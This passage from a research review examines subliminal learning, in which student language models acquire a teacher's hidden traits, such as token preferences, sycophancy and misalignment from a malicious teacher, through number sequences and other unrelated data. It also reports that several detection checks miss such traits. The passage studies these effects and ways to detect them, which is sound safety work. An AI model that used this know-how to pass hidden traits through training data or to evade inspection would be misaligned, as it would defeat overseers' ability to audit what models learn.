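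Madl tested this by training teachers to favour one token, such as "seven", and training students to copy the teachers' next-token probabilities with that token left out of the loss. The students' probability for the token still rose from about 0.00007 to an average of 0.51 on Pythia-410M, a small open model. The other tokens whose probabilities rose most had similar rows in the unembedding, and in this case were other number words. Removing the overlap between the favoured token's row and those rows cut its probability to below 0.001. Removing its row's overlap with the same number of random directions had no effect.

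Excluding the similar tokens from the loss as well had a comparable effect. The favoured token's probability fell from 0.49 to 0.33, 0.21 and 0.03 as Madl excluded the nearest 5, 20 and 100 tokens, but excluding random tokens of similar frequency left it at 0.49. The effect didn't require changes to the student's unembedding matrix, since the probability still reached 0.54 with that matrix frozen. A single direction in the final activations explained over 99% of the variation in how much each token's logit rose. Steering and overlapping rows are therefore compatible explanations, because the shift happens in the hidden layers and the overlap determines which tokens it favours.

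Madl also kept one student's hidden layers fixed and computed the favoured token's logit with different rows of output weights. Rows with no overlap gave no transfer, while rows with more overlap generally gave a larger rise in the logit. The output weights matter here, as they did for the digit student with a re-drawn class head, but the transfer happens differently. The digit network's two heads are random and nearly perpendicular, so correcting an auxiliary logit has little direct effect on the digit logits, and most of the transfer must come from what the hidden layers share.

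Overlap between related words may not be the main way the student acquires a preference in the owl experiment, where the student trains only on numbers. When Madl used number sequences and a favourite digit, the student's probability for that digit rose from about 0.00015 to only 0.017. Removing the row's overlap still eliminated the effect, but Madl doesn't claim that overlap accounts for most of a preference in that setting.

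Hadley and Gultepe suggest that random quirks of the weights account for much of the transfer. They added Gaussian noise to a model's weights and used the noisy copy as both teacher and student. The change in preference grew by a factor of 1.9 in Gemma and 1.3 in Llama, whereas noise should have weakened the transfer if learned associations between animals and numbers were responsible. They tried only one version of this test and say that it shows sensitivity to noise but doesn't prove that noise drives transfer in the original models. The result does make the language models look more like the digit network, whose auxiliary head is random by design.

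### Low-rank and full fine-tuning

Most of these experiments use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weight matrices frozen and adds to each a small trainable correction:

W = W₀ + (α/r) · B A,

where A has r rows and B has r columns. The correction has rank at most r, often 8, so it can change a layer's output in only a few directions. If subliminal learning depended on this restriction, language models would differ sharply from the digit student, which trains all its weights.

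In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) report that transfer in Qwen2.5-7B first rose and then fell as they increased the LoRA rank, peaking at rank 8 for cats and 64 for eagles. It disappeared when they trained all the weights. Other groups have tried full fine-tuning with different teachers.

| Source | How the teacher got its trait | Result of full fine-tuning |
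|---|---|---|
| Nief and colleagues | system prompt | no transfer |
| Blank and colleagues | system prompt | no transfer |
| Blank and colleagues | steering vector | weaker than with LoRA; alignment above 0.3 |
| Morgulis and Hewitt | steering vector | transfer |
| Madl | fine-tuning to favour one token | transfer |

Low rank is therefore not a general requirement. Both failures involved prompted teachers, whose signal may be too weak or too complicated to transfer through full fine-tuning, but the training settings also differed. Morgulis and Hewitt cite a post by Lawrence Feng, who found transfer at every LoRA rank after tuning the learning rate and the amount of data for each. The evidence on optimisers also conflicts. Blank and colleagues saw no transfer with plain gradient descent, while Morgulis and Hewitt obtained it with learning rates of 0.3 to 1, over 300 times those they used with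 Adam.

The measured strength of a trait can also depend on the system prompt. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned a student on numbers generated by a wolf-loving teacher, using Qwen's default system prompt, which includes the model's name. At LoRA rank 32, the student chose wolves 50.4% of the time under that prompt and 12.9% under an empty one, compared with 8.9% before training. For cats and eagles, applying the LoRA correction only at the word "Qwen" recovered most of the effect. An alignment score computed under a different system prompt could miss such a trait, just as a digit student's agreement with its teacher on noise may not extend to digits.

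### Drift in the output probabilities

A hidden-layer score also depends on which layer, token and reference vector the experimenter picks. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, measured the trait in the model's output probabilities instead. For a number sequence r, they define the preference gap as

G(r) = log P(r | trait prompt) − average of log P(r | neutral prompt),

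where the average runs over several neutral prompts. The gap is positive if the trait prompt makes the sequence more probable.

Sequences from a prompted teacher have a positive gap on average, though many individual sequences don't. Suppose the trait prompt gives each of two possible sequences a probability of 0.5, and a neutral prompt gives them 0.4 and 0.6. Their gaps are log(0.5/0.4) = 0.22 and log(0.5/0.6) = −0.18. The prompted teacher produces each sequence half the time, so the average gap is 0.02. This average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions, which is never negative.

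Liu and colleagues then measured how far the student's log-probabilities moved in the direction that separates the trait prompt from the neutral ones. A single sequence's gap barely predicted the effect of training on it for one step, with correlations from 0.05 to 0.27. When they sorted the sequences into ten groups by gap and trained a student on each group for 200 steps, the correlation between a group's average gap and its student's movement was 0.77 to 0.85. They conclude that small effects accumulate, which also fits the digit student's weakly aligned gradients. But averaging removes noise, so correlations between group averages are usually higher than those between single examples, and the comparison exaggerates how much accumulation adds.

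Liu and colleagues provide better evidence with an intervention, a penalty that applies only when the student's movement along this direction leaves a narrow band around zero. With a teacher prompted to behave maliciously, the penalty reduced the share of misaligned answers from 29.55% to 6.45%, with little loss of accuracy on the number task. Unlike the liminal penalty on the digit student, it limits movement along a single direction and stays in place until the end of training. The result shows that movement in the outputs matters, but a direction in log-probabilities needn't correspond to any single direction in a hidden layer.

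### Detecting a hidden trait

Madl concludes that the right check depends on how a trait passes from teacher to student. The coverage score worked for the digit student because digit features pass through hidden weights that student and teacher share at the start. A token preference that passes through overlapping unembedding rows doesn't depend on shared starting weights in the same way, so a low coverage score doesn't rule it out. One can instead compare the trained student with its starting model, look for tokens whose probability has risen unusually, and edit their unembedding rows.

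Deleting the token from the training targets doesn't stop the student from learning it. When Madl deleted the names of companies and products, the student's probability for the deleted name still rose to 0.40 on average. Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's false claims, was harder to detect. It transferred mainly through the hidden layers, and the student acquired about 63% of the teacher's effect, but four checks missed it in two model families. Sycophancy has no single token to look for, and coverage gave only a weak indication of it.

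Inspecting the training data with the starting model has had mixed results. For numbers from steered teachers, Hadley and Gultepe found that the average gradient in the residual stream pointed partly along the teacher's vector, clearly in Gemma and less so in Llama, but the average activations did not. Numbers from prompted teachers gave no usable signal. Even in the successful cases, Hadley and Gultepe needed to know the candidate vectors in advance.

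A probe can distinguish a teacher's outputs from the original model's without identifying the teacher's trait. The draft blog post *Subliminal Learning as a Byproduct of Superposition* describes a linear probe on the activations of Gemma 2 9B that could tell numbers written by an animal-loving teacher from numbers written by the original model. But a vector built from the same data did not resemble a vector for animals or for liking animals. The probe's labels recorded which model wrote each sequence, so the probe could have used any consistent difference in the numbers, including one that fine-tuning on an unrelated subject would also produce. A stricter test would be to train the probe on some teachers and apply it to new ones, with teachers fine-tuned on other subjects among the controls.
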